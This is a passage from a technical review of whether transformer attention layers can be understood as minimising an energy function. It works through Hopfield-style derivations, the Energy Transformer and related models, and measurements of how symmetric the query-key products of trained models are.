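A gain from replacing A with A − I supports the design claim. The derivation by Ravuri and Lawrence is closer to a counterexample to the descriptive claim, because it requires a term that the ordinary block lacks.

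A trained transformer could still supply that term in another way. The difference between the two versions is a linear function of each token's own vector, so a feed-forward layer or a head in which each token attends to itself could learn it. Researchers could look for it in trained weights. The gain in accuracy does not show whether ordinary networks learn the term, because they might lack it or might learn it too slowly.

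Measurements by Zhang and Papyan suggest that much of the smoothing comes from the Laplacian heads. In their ordinary ViT-B, the cosine similarity between an image's tokens stayed low through all layers, while in versions with many Laplacian heads it rose steeply with depth. However, tokens did become more alike in the ViT-B that Dovonon and colleagues measured, so the amount of smoothing probably depends on how the model was trained as well as on its architecture.

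Published papers also explain their gains in opposite ways. Choi and colleagues' filter slowed the rise in token similarity and improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Zhang and Papyan's heads made token similarity rise faster and also improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, though in a different model. If both less and more smoothing help, an improvement is poor evidence that ordinary attention smooths too much or too little.

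*Exclusive Self Attention* (Zhai, 2026) offers an explanation that does not involve smoothing. Zhai found that the output of attention tends to point in nearly the same direction as the token's own value vector, so the layer uses much of its capacity on information the token already has. His variant removes the part of the output that lies along that vector. It improved language models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, with larger gains on longer sequences. Subtracting the identity from A also removes a multiple of the token's own value vector, but that multiple is always 1, whereas Zhai uses the multiple that makes the result perpendicular to the vector. The Laplacian variant's gains may therefore come from the same effect. An experiment could separate the two explanations only by varying the smoothing and the token's own contribution independently.

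## An energy function that transformer layers reduce

Attention averages token vectors over a graph, but a transformer builds a new graph in every layer, so a fixed smoothness penalty need not fall from the first layer to the last. In *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022) looked for an energy function that allows for the changing graph. Such a function maps the whole set of token vectors to a single number, which each layer should lower. If ordinary trained transformers had one, the descriptive claim would be true in a strong form, because all the layers would be steps in solving one stated problem.

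### Retrieving a stored pattern

The nearest earlier result came from Hopfield networks, a model of memory from 1982. A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns. Given a damaged pattern, it moves in steps towards a stored one that resembles it, and lowers an energy as it goes. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version for vectors of real numbers. If the stored patterns are x₁ to x_N and the current state is s, the energy is

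E(s) = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ · s) + ½‖s‖²

plus terms that depend only on the stored patterns. Here β is a positive constant. The first term is low when s points the same way as some pattern, and the second keeps s from growing without limit.

The first term is concave, meaning that its graph curves downwards and lies below each of its tangents. Replacing it with the tangent at the current state gives an upper bound on the energy that touches the energy at that state. The bound is a simple quadratic function with its minimum at

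s ← Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ, with pⱼ = exp(β xⱼ · s) / Σₗ exp(β xₗ · s)

Moving s to the bound's minimum lowers the bound, or leaves it unchanged if s is already there. The energy is never above the bound, so the energy can't rise either. The new state is exactly what attention computes when s is the query and the patterns are both the keys and the values, with β = 1/√d. A separate value matrix can multiply the result afterwards, but the energy does not account for it.

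Ramsauer and colleagues proved that a single update gets very close to a stored pattern if that pattern is well separated from the rest. This matters for the comparison because a transformer layer applies attention only once. When several patterns are similar, the state moves to an average of them. They also found that heads in the first layers of trained transformers mostly average over all the patterns, while heads in higher layers average over smaller groups.

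However, this update keeps the stored patterns fixed, so it is cross-attention, in which one set of vectors queries another. In self-attention every token is both a query and a pattern, so the patterns change too, and the expression above can increase. For example, suppose two tokens have the values 1 and −1, and β = 1. If the patterns stay fixed, the first token moves to 0.76 and the expression falls from −0.63 to −0.67. In self-attention the second token also moves, to −0.76. With the patterns now at 0.76 and −0.76, the expression is −0.56, higher than its initial value.

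*Centroid Transformers* (2021) came closer to self-attention. It defines an energy over all pairs of tokens, and a gradient step on that energy resembles self-attention without the division that makes the softmax weights sum to one.

### Four obstacles

Yang and colleagues work with a simplified encoder layer:

Y ← ReLU(softmax(Y A Y') Y F)

Each row of Y is a token, the matrix A combines the query and key matrices, and F stands for the feed-forward layer. ReLU is the function that replaces negative entries with zero. They list four obstacles to finding an energy for this layer:

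- Attention makes the tokens interact, so the energy can't be a sum of separate terms for each token.
- The layer has two different parts, and a step that lowers one part's function may raise the other's.
- Earlier work had interpreted ReLU as an optimisation step in simpler networks, but nobody knew whether the energy would still fall when ReLU follows both an attention step and a feed-forward step.
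- Trained weight matrices are usually asymmetric, but the linear map y → Fy is the gradient of a function only if F is symmetric. The gradient of y'Fy, for example, is (F + F')y.

They offer at least partial solutions to the first three and leave the fourth open.

### Softmax attention from a sum over pairs

For the attention part, they propose the energy

E₁(Y) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) + ½‖Y‖²

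The double sum covers all pairs of tokens, including each token with itself, and ‖Y‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Y. The pair term is lowest when all tokens coincide, and the norm term is lowest when they are all zero.

The derivation uses the same device as the Hopfield network. Write z for half the squared distance between two tokens. The function −exp(−z) is concave in z and has slope exp(−z), so its tangent at the current distance gives the bound

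−exp(−z) ≤ wᵢⱼz + constant, with wᵢⱼ = exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

where the weight wᵢⱼ uses the current positions of the tokens. Adding up these bounds over all pairs gives wᵢⱼ times half the squared distance, summed over i and j. For each coordinate x of the token vectors, this is x'Lx, where L is the Laplacian of the graph with weights wᵢⱼ.

The objective therefore determines the graph, since the edge weights are the slopes of the energy at the current distances. The weights still change from layer to layer, as in Do and colleagues' image network, but here each layer's penalty is an upper bound on the same pair term, so a layer that lowers its penalty also lowers the pair term.

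As on a fixed graph, a gradient step rescaled by node degree is neighbour averaging. Counting each token's weight of 1 on itself, the update is

yᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

As in Do and colleagues' module, these normalised weights are a softmax. They match dot-product attention when all token vectors have the same length, which layer normalisation can ensure. Applying the energy to linearly transformed tokens introduces a trained matrix A = BB', which is therefore always symmetric. A smaller step keeps part of the old vector, as a residual connection does. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) compares distance-based attention without trained matrices to a step of mean-shift, a clustering method that moves each point to the average of the points around it.

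The same derivation works if each token attends only to some of the others, provided that whenever one token attends to another, the second also attends to the first. It does not cover models that generate text, where later tokens attend to earlier ones but not the reverse.

### Two tokens, and a gap in the proof

In the earlier example of two tokens with the values 1 and −1, the squared distance is 4, so the weight between them is exp(−2), or 0.135, and each token's weight on itself is 1. After normalisation, each token has a weight of 0.88 on itself and 0.12 on the other, so the first token moves from 1 to 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

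| Tokens | Pair term | Norm term | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 (start) | −2.27 | 1.00 | −1.27 |
| 0.76 and −0.76 (one attention update) | −2.63 | 0.58 | −2.05 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 (both halved, no attention) | −3.21 | 0.25 | −2.96 |
| 0 and 0 (minimum) | −4.00 | 0.00 | −4.00 |

The energy falls as intended, but minimising the bound completely, instead of taking one step, sets both tokens to zero at once, whatever the input was. A network of this kind keeps information about its input only because it stops before the energy reaches its minimum.

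Yang and colleagues prevent this by replacing the norm term with ½‖Y − X‖², which penalises distance from the original tokens X. The bound is then minimised at Y = (I + 2L)⁻¹X, the same low-pass filter that removes noise from a signal on a known graph. In the example, repeatedly minimising the bound and updating the weights leaves the tokens at about 0.22 and −0.22, much closer together than they started but still distinct.

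The norm term also breaks the proof that attention lowers E₁. Softmax averaging is a scaled gradient step on the pair term alone. Yang and colleagues include the norm term in their proof and divide each token's gradient by its second derivative, to which the norm term contributes 1. They then treat this 1 as the token's softmax weight on itself, which also equals 1. The two agree in the denominator, but in the numerator the gradient of the norm term cancels the token's own vector, and the correct step would send the first token to −0.12 instead of 0.76.

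So the theorem is wrong as stated. Softmax averaging can leave E₁ unchanged at a point that isn't stationary, and it can also raise E₁. A single token at the value 1 stays where it is under averaging, although moving it towards zero would lower the energy. With three tokens at 30, 30 and 29, averaging raises the energy by about 0.66. The token at 29 moves up by more than the other two move down in total, which adds 2.14 to the norm term, while the pair term falls by only 1.48.

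The result survives without the norm term, since averaging does always lower the pair term or leave it unchanged. It also nearly survives with the anchor. If each pair counts once, as in the proof, the correct step for the anchored energy is

yᵢ ← (xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ), with sums over the other tokens

In the first layer, yᵢ equals xᵢ, and this is exactly softmax attention. In later layers, each token averages the current vectors of the others with its own original vector.

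### Alternating attention and feed-forward steps

For the feed-forward part, Yang and colleagues use a second energy, E₂, that is quadratic in each token separately. A gradient step on E₂ multiplies every token by a symmetric matrix. A layer takes a step on E₁ and then, from the new position, a step on E₂. The question is whether the two steps together reduce E₁ + E₂.

A one-dimensional example shows that alternating gradient steps on two functions can increase their sum. Let f(y) = ½(y − 1)² and g(y) = ½(y + 1)². Their sum is y² + 1, which is lowest at y = 0. If each round takes a gradient step of size ½ on f and then one on g, it replaces y with (y − 1)/4. Starting from 4, y moves to 0.75 and the sum falls from 17 to 1.56. Starting from 0, y moves to −0.25 and the sum rises from 1 to 1.06. With further rounds, y converges to −1/3.

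At the minimum of the sum, the gradients of f and g cancel but neither is zero, so the step on f moves y away. The step on g doesn't exactly undo this because it starts from a different point. Far from the minimum, both gradients point roughly the same way, and the different starting point is harmless. Yang and colleagues proved that the sum falls as long as the gradient of f is not too large relative to the gradient of the sum. In the example, their condition fails only between −1/3 and 0.2, which is exactly where the sum rises. With a step size of 0.1, this interval shrinks to about −0.05 to 0.05.

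For the transformer, the theorem guarantees descent outside a ball around the optimum of the convex upper bound. It requires both functions to be strongly convex, which restricts the feed-forward matrix, and it requires small steps. Full softmax averaging fixes the step size of the attention part, so a designer who wants a smaller ball has to keep more of the old vector in each layer. The bound also changes with the graph, and the ball moves with it. (The same split into an energy for interactions and one for single tokens is the starting point of *YuriiFormer* (2026), which replaces plain gradient steps with accelerated ones.)

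To account for ReLU, the energy function includes a penalty that is zero if all entries of a token are non-negative and infinite otherwise. ReLU maps any vector to the nearest one with zero penalty. Soft-thresholding plays the equivalent role for the sparsity penalty in ISTA. With the ReLU penalty, the proof that the energy decreases needs a further condition, roughly that the step is not too large compared with the entries it changes. The resulting layer ends with ReLU, so every token it outputs is non-negative. In the original transformer, ReLU sits between the two feed-forward matrices, and token vectors can have negative entries.

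If one energy function covers the whole network, all layers must also share the same weights. Yang and colleagues argue that a larger network with shared weights can imitate a finite stack of layers with different weights. They also argue that symmetric matrices can imitate asymmetric ones if the token vectors are longer. Both arguments are about what a larger network could compute, and neither identifies an energy function for an actual transformer's weights.

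### Measuring the energy on film reviews

The conditions of these theorems are hard to check on real data, so Yang and colleagues measured the energy directly. They ran 12-layer transformers on IMDB and SST2, two film-review datasets used to test sentiment classification. They computed the energy after each layer for 200 randomly chosen test examples, first with random weights and then after 2,000 training steps. For the trained models, they used the energy with the anchor to the input. On average, the energy fell at every layer on both datasets, before and after training.

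The result is encouraging for the theory, since neither the alternating steps nor ReLU stopped the descent within 12 layers. But the model already had the symmetric weights that the derivation needs, so the experiment could not test whether training produces such weights in a standard transformer.

Falling energy is also weak evidence that a layer performs the derived step. In the two-token example, halving both tokens without attention lowers the energy more than attention does, and the same is true of the anchored version. Many other operations that shrink vectors or pull them together would also lower the energy. The energy falls even with random weights, so that fall cannot be something the network learned. A more demanding test would compare the direction of each layer's update with the gradient of the energy, or compare attention with a control that shrinks the tokens by the same amount.

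Once trained, later unrolled transformers did not always reduce the energy. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* explains that the learned parameters may violate the conditions under which the layers reduce it, and that training minimises a task loss that differs from the energy.

### The Energy Transformer

Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, avoided these difficulties by starting from an energy and accepting whatever layer it produced. Their attention energy for one head is

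E = −(1/β) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(β kⱼ · qᵢ)

where the inner sum leaves out token i itself. It resembles the Hopfield energy, but the keys are computed from the current tokens and move with them.

Each token appears in this energy as both a query and a key, so its gradient has two parts. As a query, token i moves towards the keys that match its query, which is ordinary attention with the value vectors replaced by keys multiplied by the transposed query matrix. As a key, it moves towards the queries of the tokens that attend to it. Ordinary attention lacks this second part, which Hoover and colleagues show is essential for repeated updates to lower the energy. The second part roughly doubles the arithmetic in attention, but it allows the query and key matrices to differ, so the design does not need the symmetric matrix in Yang, Huang and Wipf's derivation.

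A Hopfield network with learned patterns replaces the feed-forward layer. It is equivalent to a feed-forward layer whose second matrix is the transpose of its first. Attention and the Hopfield network act on the same token vectors in parallel, so adding their updates gives the gradient of the total energy and avoids the problem of alternating steps. The design also accommodates layer normalisation. Hoover and colleagues prove that the energy never rises if the tokens move continuously. An implementation approximates this movement in finite steps by applying one block repeatedly.

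The researchers trained the network to fill in ImageNet images with half of the patches hidden. After 12 steps it reproduced textures such as dog fur well, but it sometimes missed larger structure. In one picture, it failed to restore both eyes of a dog. Tokens can be decoded into image patches at every step, so the researchers could see what each part of the network did. Attention contributed most of the useful signal to hidden patches in the early steps, and the Hopfield network sharpened them later. This is more than the narrow kind of interpretability offers, although the evidence comes from a few images.

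They also tested the network on finding anomalies in graphs, such as fake reviews and fraudulent accounts, with either 1% or 40% of the nodes used for training. Across four datasets, it had a higher macro-F1 score (the F1 score averaged over the two classes) than a graph transformer in all eight comparisons. It scored higher than BWGNN, a graph network for the same task, in six comparisons and lower in two. In graph classification, it had the best accuracy on seven of eight datasets, with an increase from 78.9% to 99.8% on one. Gains of that size need replication, since the competing scores came from earlier publications. For graph classification, they also stacked several blocks with their own normalisation parameters, so the whole network no longer had a single energy function.

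Other researchers have since applied the design to flow-field reconstruction in *Operator Learning for Reconstructing Flow Fields from Sparse Measurements* (2025) and worked out an electronic version in *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025).

### The same form with the opposite sign

Low energy in the Energy Transformer means that queries match keys, which tends to align tokens. Hu, Zou and Xu (2025), in *Hyperspherical Energy Transformer with Recurrent Depth*, wanted to prevent tokens from collapsing into one point, so they reversed the sign:

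E = +(1/β) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(β zᵢ · zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is token i after projection to a smaller space and rescaling to a fixed length. Lowering this energy pushes the tokens apart over the surface of a sphere. A second energy, which produces the feed-forward layer, pulls tokens in the original space towards a set of learned directions. The resulting attention layer subtracts a weighted sum of the other tokens instead of adding it. It has two softmax terms, one normalised over rows and one over columns. Hu and colleagues report that the model performs comparably to or better than an ordinary transformer on Sudoku and on filling in hidden parts of images, with fewer parameters.

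Two opposing energies thus lead to layers that both look like attention. In an ordinary transformer, the value and output matrices can supply either sign, as in Dovonon and colleagues' simplified layer. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the general form of attention which energy, if any, a trained head lowers. *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025), which covers softmax, linear and gated attention in one framework, calls energy "merely an interpretation of the implicit objective function".

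### Energies for text generation

The second part of the Energy Transformer's gradient sends information from a token back to the tokens it attends to. In a text generator, this would give earlier positions information about the words they are supposed to predict. *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each token its own energy, which depends only on that token and those before it. The model updates each token to lower that token's energy, without accounting for the effect on the energies of later tokens. This removes the backward part of the gradient, and the update has the form of ordinary attention with a restricted value matrix.

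The guarantee is therefore weaker, because a token's energy can rise while earlier tokens are still moving. The first token depends on no other token, so it settles first, then the second can settle, and so on. Dehmamy and colleagues prove that each token's energy eventually falls if the matrix that scales the steps has a particular form. They tested a model that meets this condition by running it for 30 steps on nested arithmetic problems. The final energy was always lower than the initial energy, although individual tokens' energies fluctuated. They state that the conditions for descent don't necessarily give the best-performing models. A language model that applies its block only 12 times may stop before the steady descent begins.

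Their comparison on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, distinguishes two possible drawbacks of the design. All three models have vectors of 768 numbers and a depth of 12.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, different weights in each layer | 124 | 2.921 |
| Recurrent GPT, one layer applied repeatedly | 85 | 3.454 |
| NRGPT | 90 | 3.467 |

NRGPT performs about as well as the recurrent GPT, with a difference well within the variation between training runs, but both perform much worse than the ordinary GPT. In this comparison, sharing one set of weights across all layers harms performance much more than deriving the layer from an energy, although the ordinary GPT also has more parameters. This makes a single energy for a whole trained language model less plausible, because the different weights of its layers evidently matter. *Energy-Based Transformers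 as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) describes experiments that treat NRGPT's per-token energy at intermediate steps as a possible predictor of how long people take to read a word.

In *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) replace the single energy with a separate one for each layer and keep different weights in each layer. Within a layer, they hold all incoming vectors fixed and update a copy of each token, as in the Hopfield network. One gradient step is then multi-head attention with a residual connection, if the value matrix equals the key matrix and the output matrix equals the query matrix. A similar condition on the feed-forward layer ties two of its three matrices. Each layer lowers its own energy, but nothing links that energy to the next layer's.

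They trained language models with up to a few hundred million parameters. Tying the attention matrices halved the number of attention parameters and affected prediction error only slightly. With two gradient steps per layer, some versions did better than the Llama-style baseline transformer. Tying the feed-forward matrices increased the error more, and two steps only narrowed the gap. At this scale, these results support the design claim for attention and suggest that separate value and output matrices are partly redundant.

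Taking three or more steps per layer brought no consistent improvement. This is harder to explain if the purpose of a layer is to minimise its energy, because further steps should bring the tokens closer to the minimum. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of training through many repeated steps, and they found gains with up to eight steps in a small synthetic problem. Another possible explanation is that the energy mainly provides a useful direction for the first steps, and that its minimum is not a good place for the tokens to end up, as in Yang, Huang and Wipf's example of two tokens at zero.

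## Whether trained transformers meet the energy function's conditions

Yang and colleagues measured a falling energy in transformers they had built with symmetric weight matrices. Ordinary training does not impose this symmetry, and it gives each layer its own weights. Whether the energy account describes ordinarily trained transformers therefore depends on what conditions a transformer must meet for its layers to lower an energy, and on how closely trained weights meet them.

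### What an energy requires of the weight matrices

Leaving out the division by √d, the affinity of token i with token j is xᵢ'Axⱼ, where A = Q'K is the query-key product. A simple energy for such affinities has one term for every pair of tokens:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(xᵢ'Axⱼ)

As in the Energy Transformer, the direction that lowers E fastest for token i has a query part and a key part:

½ Σⱼ exp(xᵢ'Axⱼ) Axⱼ + ½ Σⱼ exp(xⱼ'Axᵢ) A'xⱼ

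The left part is, up to the factor ½, what an attention head with value matrix A computes before the softmax divides by the total. An ordinary head does not compute the right part, but if A is symmetric, the two parts are equal and their sum is a single attention operation. An ordinary head can therefore lower this energy if its query-key product is symmetric and its value matrix (combined with the output matrix) equals that product.

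The value matrix can also be PA, where P is any positive definite matrix, meaning that P is symmetric and v'Pv is positive for every nonzero vector v. Multiplying a downhill direction by such a matrix leaves it pointing downhill. A layer that averages the tokens themselves, as in Yang and colleagues' derivation, corresponds to P = A⁻¹, which is positive definite only if A is.

Any query-key product A is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(A + A'), and an antisymmetric part, ½(A − A'). If N is antisymmetric, x'Nx is zero for every x. *Balancing Fidelity and Diversity in Diffusion Models via Symmetric Attention Decomposition* (2026) applies this fact to the attention layers of image generators and concludes that the antisymmetric part adds nothing to a quadratic energy but makes the state circulate.

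### A token that travels in a circle

Circulation can rule out any energy function. For example, a transformer layer might have a single token at (1, 0) and a value matrix that rotates vectors by 90 degrees. The token can only attend to itself, so its attention weight is 1 and the attention output is (0, 1). The residual connection adds this to the token to give (1, 1), which is normalised to length one, giving (0.71, 0.71). The layer has therefore turned the token by 45 degrees. If every layer has the same weights, the token reaches (0, 1) after two layers and (−1, 0) after four, and returns to (1, 0) after eight.

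After eight of these layers the token is back where it started, so no function of the token can fall at every layer. A function that never rises would have to be constant on all eight points. Even with only one such layer, no function can fall for every possible input, because the eight points are all possible inputs and the layer maps each to the next.

A lone token gets an attention weight of 1 whatever the query and key matrices are, so they have no influence here. A symmetric query-key product is therefore not enough, and the value matrix must also meet its own condition. The example proves that the general form of a transformer layer does not guarantee that an energy function exists, but it does not show whether trained layers rotate their tokens in this way.

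### A separate energy for each layer

The argument no longer works if each layer may have its own energy, but then the claim loses its content. Suppose a layer turns the input X into F(X), and define its energy as

½‖Y − F(X)‖²

where X stays fixed and Y is the variable. At Y = X the gradient is X − F(X), so a gradient step of size 1 leads exactly to F(X), the minimum. This works for any layer of any network, trained or random. In the rotation example, the first layer's energy is half the squared distance to (0.71, 0.71), the second layer's is half the squared distance to (0, 1), and each layer minimises its own energy perfectly. Since every possible network passes, passing is not evidence of anything.

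The claim is informative about transformers only if it restricts the energy. One restriction is that the formula may contain the current tokens and the weights, but not the layer's output or a copy of its input from which that output could be computed. The rotating layer fails this test even on its own. Yang and colleagues' anchored energy does contain the network's original input, but only in a simple distance term that they chose without reference to the layers' outputs.

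Another restriction is that all layers share one energy function, or that some rule prevents a layer from undoing the previous layer's progress. Without such a restriction, every layer could lower its own energy while the tokens cycle through the same values. A weaker option lets the layers have different energies but requires a fixed relation between their matrices, as Xu and colleagues do with their tied attention matrices. Such ties make the descriptive claim testable, because anyone can look for them in the weights of an ordinary model.

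*YuriiFormer* keeps different query, key and value matrices in every layer. It describes attention as the gradient of a single interaction energy, after a "change of coordinates" by the query and key matrices and then a modification by the value matrix. Either step can stop the update from following the energy's gradient. A change of coordinates applies the same matrix to both tokens, which always produces a symmetric matrix product, but separate query and key matrices generally do not. An arbitrary value matrix can turn the gradient in any direction. In the rotation example it turns the gradient by 90 degrees, so the token moves along a line of constant energy. The paper does not claim that transformers minimise or maximise one fixed energy, because different layers may pull tokens together or push them apart.

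### Softmax and the geometry of the step

Gradient steps on the energy E give attention with unnormalised weights. Once the softmax divides the weights by their total, the update is no longer the ordinary gradient of any function, even with symmetric affinities. If it were, a small shift of token 2 would change token 1's update exactly as much as an equal shift of token 1 changes token 2's update. This symmetry fails for two tokens at 1 and 0, with A and the value matrix both equal to 1. A small shift of token 2 changes the softmax average at token 1 by 0.07 times the shift, while an equal shift of token 1 changes the average at token 2 by 0.50 times.

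Multiplying each token's average by its softmax denominator (3.72 for token 1 and 2 for token 2) repairs this, because both numbers become 1. So softmax attention is the gradient divided by a positive number that differs between tokens. Mathematicians express this as a change of geometry, in which moving a token with a large denominator counts as a longer step. Softmax attention is steepest descent in this geometry. *YuriiFormer* credits this result, for layers whose query, key and value matrices are all the identity, to Geshkovski and colleagues (2025), who treat tokens as interacting particles.

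The change of geometry affects how fast each token moves, but not its direction. If the tokens moved continuously, E would still fall. But a real layer takes one large step, which the guarantee for continuous motion does not cover.

Sander and colleagues (2022), in *Sinkformers*, changed the normalisation instead. They rescale rows and columns in turn until both sum to one. With symmetric affinities the resulting weights pᵢⱼ are symmetric too, and they minimise

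−Σ pᵢⱼ xᵢ · xⱼ + Σ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

among all non-negative weights whose rows and columns sum to one. Because the weights already minimise this cost, the small changes in them that follow from moving a token do not affect it to first order. The gradient of the minimum with respect to token i is therefore −2 Σⱼ pᵢⱼxⱼ, which is attention in the ordinary geometry. Standard transformers normalise only the rows.

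A layer with several heads can also raise the sum of the heads' energies, even if every head satisfies the symmetry conditions, because each head divides by its own denominator. Suppose a single token has the value 1, one head has A = 1 and the other has A = −2, and each value matrix equals its head's A. The negative gradient of the summed energy is e − 2e⁻², or about +2.45, so a small increase in the token's value would lower the energy. But each head's only attention weight is 1, so the heads contribute 1 and −2, which add to −1. With a residual connection, the token moves from 1 to 0, and the summed energy rises from −1.43 to −1. Some other function might fall, but it would not simply be the sum of the heads' energies.

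### How symmetric are trained query-key products?

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the symmetry of the query-key product depends on the training task. When a model learns to predict token i from token j, training adds a multiple of the matrix xᵢxⱼ' to this product. An encoder, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, may also learn to predict j from i, which adds a multiple of the transpose xⱼxᵢ'. If the two multiples are about equal, as the paper assumes, their sum is symmetric. A decoder, which generates text, learns only to predict later tokens from earlier ones, so training doesn't add the transpose for the same pair.

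They tested this on dozens of published models. Their symmetry score is the sum of squared entries of the symmetric part minus that of the antisymmetric part, divided by the sum for the whole matrix. A symmetric matrix should score 1, an antisymmetric one −1, and a large random one about 0. However, their printed formula also multiplies the result by 2, which contradicts this range, and it is unclear whether their published scores include this factor. The table therefore converts each score into the symmetric part's share of the squared entries twice, once assuming the score includes the factor and once assuming it doesn't.

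| Model | Type | Median score over layers | Symmetric share without the factor 2 | Symmetric share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | encoder | 0.72 | 86% | 68% |
| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | 76% | 63% |
| RoBERTa-base | encoder | 0.49 | 75% | 62% |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | 59% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 | 58% | 54% |
| LLaMA2-7B | decoder | 0.12 | 56% | 53% |
| LLaMA3-8B | decoder | 0.00 | 50% | 50% |

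Encoders are generally more symmetric than decoders, as predicted, although ModernBERT is close to GPT-2. None of these models comes near the 100% that an exact energy requires, and LLaMA3-8B scores no higher than a random matrix.

Training also moves encoders away from exact symmetry. Saponati and colleagues trained small encoders whose key matrix initially equalled the query matrix, so that the product started out symmetric. The products became less symmetric during training, though they stayed more symmetric than those of models with an ordinary start. Some symmetry evidently helps, since five of the six models that started symmetric reached a lower final loss than the ordinary models. The largest improvement was from 1.106 to 0.907, for a four-layer model trained on the RedPajama text collection.

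These scores are limited because the researchers summed the query-key products of all heads in a layer before measuring symmetry. Each head has its own softmax, so an energy function requires each head's product to be symmetric on its own. If two heads' products are transposes of each other, their sum is symmetric even if neither product is. The symmetric parts of different heads can also cancel in the sum.

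O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, measured 9,512 heads separately in 14 decoder models, from Pythia-70M to Mistral-Small-24B. The symmetric share of a random head is almost exactly 50%. In each model, between 76% and 99% of the heads were above this value, and some heads were almost entirely symmetric. Decoder heads thus lean towards symmetry more consistently than the layer sums suggest. However, the count includes heads that are only slightly above 50%, so it is weak evidence that typical heads are close to symmetric.

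Large models with scores near zero, such as LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, also share each key matrix among several query matrices. One key matrix cannot equal several different query matrices, so their low scores may partly reflect this design. Mistral-Small has the same design, but its heads still tend towards symmetry when O'Desky measures them individually.

### Positive and negative directions

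O'Desky also found that the symmetric part of every head has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Energies based on distances between tokens, including the one Yang and colleagues use, require a product of the form BB', which has no negative eigenvalues, so no head in the survey meets this condition.

Equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues alone are not evidence about training, because O'Desky proved that they occur for almost any choice of query and key matrices, provided the head's dimension is at most half that of the token vectors. A head with nearly identical query and key matrices would also have equal numbers, but its negative eigenvalues would be tiny.

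In trained heads, the negative eigenvalues are large. O'Desky's pairing score is 1 if every positive eigenvalue has a negative counterpart of the same size, and 0 if all eigenvalues have the same sign. The median score ranges from 0.77 to 0.87 across the 14 models. If we measure the positive and negative groups by the square root of the sum of their squared eigenvalues, a score of 0.77 means the smaller group is at least 72% the size of the larger. Most heads therefore have many directions in which a token's affinity is highest with tokens unlike itself.

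This rules out the distance-based energy for these heads, but the pair energy E allows a symmetric query-key product with negative eigenvalues, as long as the value matrix has the matching form PA. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) provides an indirect check on that form. If a head's value matrix followed its query-key product, heads whose query-key eigenvalues are mostly positive should tend to copy the tokens they attend to. Li found no significant correlation between copying and the share of positive eigenvalues among GPT-2's 144 heads. This is evidence against a general relationship between the two matrices, although comparing them directly in each head would be a better test.

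### Does the asymmetric part matter?

A head could be nearly symmetric in practice if its antisymmetric part did not affect the model's predictions. Li tested this in GPT-2 by removing each part separately from one head at a time. Removing the antisymmetric part never raised the model's general prediction error by more than 0.02. The increases totalled 0.39 across all heads, compared with 2.60 for removing the symmetric part. Li reports that Jamil and Kapadia (2026) also found the symmetric part far more important when they removed one part from all heads of GPT-2 Large at once.

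But a few heads need the antisymmetric part. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time. When Li removed the antisymmetric part of one such head in GPT-2, the error on repeated sequences rose from 0.21 to 1.77. The same change in a head that attends to the preceding token raised this error by about half. Induction heads as a group have relatively symmetric products, and neither the size of the antisymmetric part nor any other measure Li tried predicted which heads needed it. An energy that ignores a small antisymmetric part may therefore describe most heads fairly well but miss part of a mechanism the model relies on.

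Many newer models also have a source of direction that a score for the query-key product misses. Rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the effective product varies with the distance between two tokens. O'Desky measured this product only at distance zero, and a head whose product is symmetric there can still favour the token before over the token after. Li removed the part of the rotation responsible for this preference from single heads in three models. For the most affected head in each model, the removal raised the error on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410M, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B.

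ALBERT, an encoder that applies the same layer weights at every depth, is a natural test case for the condition that all layers share one energy. ALBERT-base also has one of the highest symmetry scores, so among these models it comes closest to meeting both conditions. But weight sharing does not seem to produce symmetry reliably. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports no significant difference between BERT and ALBERT in the strength of the antisymmetric part. In Saponati and colleagues' table, the largest ALBERT has a symmetry score of 0.46, about the same as BERT-large at 0.44.

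### Imitating an asymmetric network with a larger symmetric one

Yang and colleagues' reply to the problem of asymmetry was that a symmetric network with longer token vectors can imitate an asymmetric one. The rotating token shows how this can work. Let M be the matrix that turns the token x by 45 degrees, and replace x with a longer vector made of three slots, which start as x, 0 and 0. At each step, every slot passes ½M times its content to the next slot and ½M' times its content to the previous one. The matrix S for the whole step is symmetric, because M' is the transpose of M. Two steps give

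(x, 0, 0) → (0, ½Mx, 0) → (¼x, 0, ¼M²x)

The last slot now contains x turned by 90 degrees, just as after two layers of the original network, but at a quarter of the length. Each step is also a gradient step on the energy ½z'(I − S)z, where z is the long vector. This energy falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to 0.0625. Imitating all eight layers takes nine slots. The rotated token still returns to its original direction, but in a different slot, so the long vector never returns to its starting point and the energy can keep falling.

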